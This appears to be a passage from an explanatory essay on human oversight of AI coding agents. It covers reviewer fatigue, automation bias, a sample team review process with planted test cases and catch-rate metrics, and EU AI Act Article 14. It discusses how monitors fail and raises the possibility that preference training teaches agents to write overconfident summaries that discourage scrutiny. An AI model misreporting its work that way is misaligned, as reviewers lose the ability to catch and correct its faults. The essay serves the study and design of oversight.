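Passi and Singh recommend showing people the few signs that would reveal an important failure. One scientist in the biology laboratory used a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so he could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the plot can still look normal when an agent has attached every label to the wrong video frame, which can happen if it confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

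Passi and Singh also warn that users may take the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. They want organisations that deploy agents to give reviewers dedicated time, training, and the authority to stop an agent or revoke its access. Their fieldwork took place in one laboratory, so it shows how such failures happen but not how often.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) claim in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent does more of the work, people get less practice at it and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared when the agent most needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this the "irony of automation" in 1983.

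Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make the problem worse, because developers use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries without reading them carefully, and developers count those approvals as successes, they may train agents to write more confident summaries that give fewer reasons to look closely. Faults would then be even harder for reviewers to notice.

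They respond to three objections:

| Objection | Reply from Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The harm to people's thinking is small, and people will adapt, as they did to search engines | A search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions they must authorise, and agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt |
| Better explanations and records will solve the problem | They help, but people often don't read them closely, and they can't fix long sessions or a lack of expertise |
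| Better-aligned AI won't need human oversight | Nobody has shown that this will happen, and training on people's preferences can reward the answers that make them less sceptical |

The second reply is the strongest. Grunde-McLaughlin's clearer display made participants more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors, and no display can give reviewers more time. The reply to the first objection is weaker because part of its evidence comes from self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people review an agent.

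The general claim is also too strong. Dissanayake's participants improved after seeing their first results, and frequent users of agents did no worse than others. Whether reviewing wears people down or helps them improve may depend on whether they find out what they missed. The training problem is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't show that it has happened to any agent. Passi is an author of both works and of Dhanorkar's interview study, so the agreement among the three isn't independent confirmation.

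Someone who builds agents could reply that asking people to do more also has drawbacks. Passi and Singh accept that agents would lose much of their value if users had to review every action. Mitchell and colleagues' remedies also include automated checks and limits on what agents may do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether builders and employers will also accept the parts of oversight that slow the work down.

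### A review process for one team

Suppose six developers use coding agents that can also change a production database, pay for cloud services and email customers. The agents take 2,000 actions a day. The team could divide them like this:

- **Actions in a sandbox and other reversible work:** a classifier screens them, and people check the finished work in an audit.
- **Commands the agents never need:** the team forbids them outright.
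- **Production changes, payments and messages to other people:** the classifier screens them and a person approves them, about 40 times a day.
- **Blocked actions that an agent can't work around:** a person decides, about 10 times a day.

The developer who set the task knows what they authorised, so they should answer questions about what they meant. A colleague should approve production changes, because the developer may be in a hurry to finish. Mitchell et al. recommend this kind of separation. The colleague will know less about the task, so each request should include the original instructions, the relevant earlier steps, and the combined effect of those steps and the proposed action.

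**Protected time.** In Hossain's experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request with that information. At that rate, 50 requests take about 28 minutes. If the team also audits ten pull requests a day at 11 minutes each, the work takes about two hours and 20 minutes in total. One developer could take this duty each day, with no other work during those hours. Fifty requests would be too many for a reviewer with Turan's capacity of 25, but no one knows these developers' real capacity. They could split the requests between a morning and an afternoon reviewer until they have their own data.

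Requests that can wait should arrive in batches at set times, grouped by task. This interrupts the reviewer less often and lets them see how actions combine, such as when an agent copies customer records and later emails the file. But a reviewer who gets ten similar requests in a row might approve them all without reading, so batches should be short.

**Resumption notes.** If something urgent interrupts an audit, the software should show which checks the reviewer has finished. The reviewer can add a line about what they planned to do next.

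The team could plant two harmless imitations of dangerous actions each day and vary the kind. Two a day is too few to make danger seem common, so their main use is to measure the catch rate. After 60 working days the team would have 120 cases, enough for one side of a comparison that could detect a large change in that rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break or retraining. But a reviewer who catches 84% of planted cases will normally miss about one in six, so a run of misses is better evidence of a problem than a single miss.

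**Second reviewers.** Two people should approve the few changes that nobody could undo, and each should decide before seeing the other's answer. Having a second person review everything would double the workload and could make both people less careful.

Only two of these choices have been tried on people overseeing agents:

| Choice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Screening routine actions automatically | Tested | Anthropic's own studies of its coding agent |
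| Showing instructions, earlier steps and combined effects | Tested | Hossain's experiment with 80 volunteers |
| Having a person approve high-stakes actions | Untested | Anthropic's advice and some engineers' practice |
| Having a colleague approve production changes | Untested | Recommendation only |
| Reviewing requests in batches | Untested | Recommendation only |
| Limiting requests per reviewer | Untested | Simulations with assumed fatigue |
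| Protecting review time | Transferred from another job | Studies of interrupted nurses, with mixed results |
| Recording completed checks | Transferred from another job | A simulated chemotherapy unit, where nurses also had other safeguards |
| Letting reviewers choose their breaks during audits | Transferred from another job | Mammogram readers and airport screeners |
| Avoiding reviews after the tenth hour of work | Transferred from another job | Errors late in radiology shifts |
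| Using planted cases to improve detection | Transferred from another job | Screening work and laboratory searches |
| Using second reviewers | Transferred from another job | Medical screening, with mixed results |

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. They also suggest tracking how long requests have been waiting, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, the share of actions sent to people, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the team should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

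The catch rate for planted cases is the most useful of these measures, but the team also needs a false alarm rate, which it could measure by planting safe actions that look alarming or by having a colleague recheck a sample of refusals. Review times and approval rates are harder to interpret. For example, a reviewer who speeds up may have become careless or more skilled. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use such data to monitor staff, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score.

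Reid and colleagues also suggest giving reviewers the same cases under a normal workload and again with plenty of time. If reviewers catch many more problems with more time, the team should reduce the workload. If they miss the same problems both times, they probably need better evidence or more expertise.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits and watch for unexpected behaviour. In the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other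 physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

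Many coding agents will probably fall outside Article 14, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for rather than whether it can delete a database. Where it does apply, making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough for effective oversight. Warning Mackworth's participants to concentrate didn't help, and the students in Vance's app store study became less careful even though they knew the rules.

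Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of requests per reviewer. Technical standards could add such details, and a provider that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
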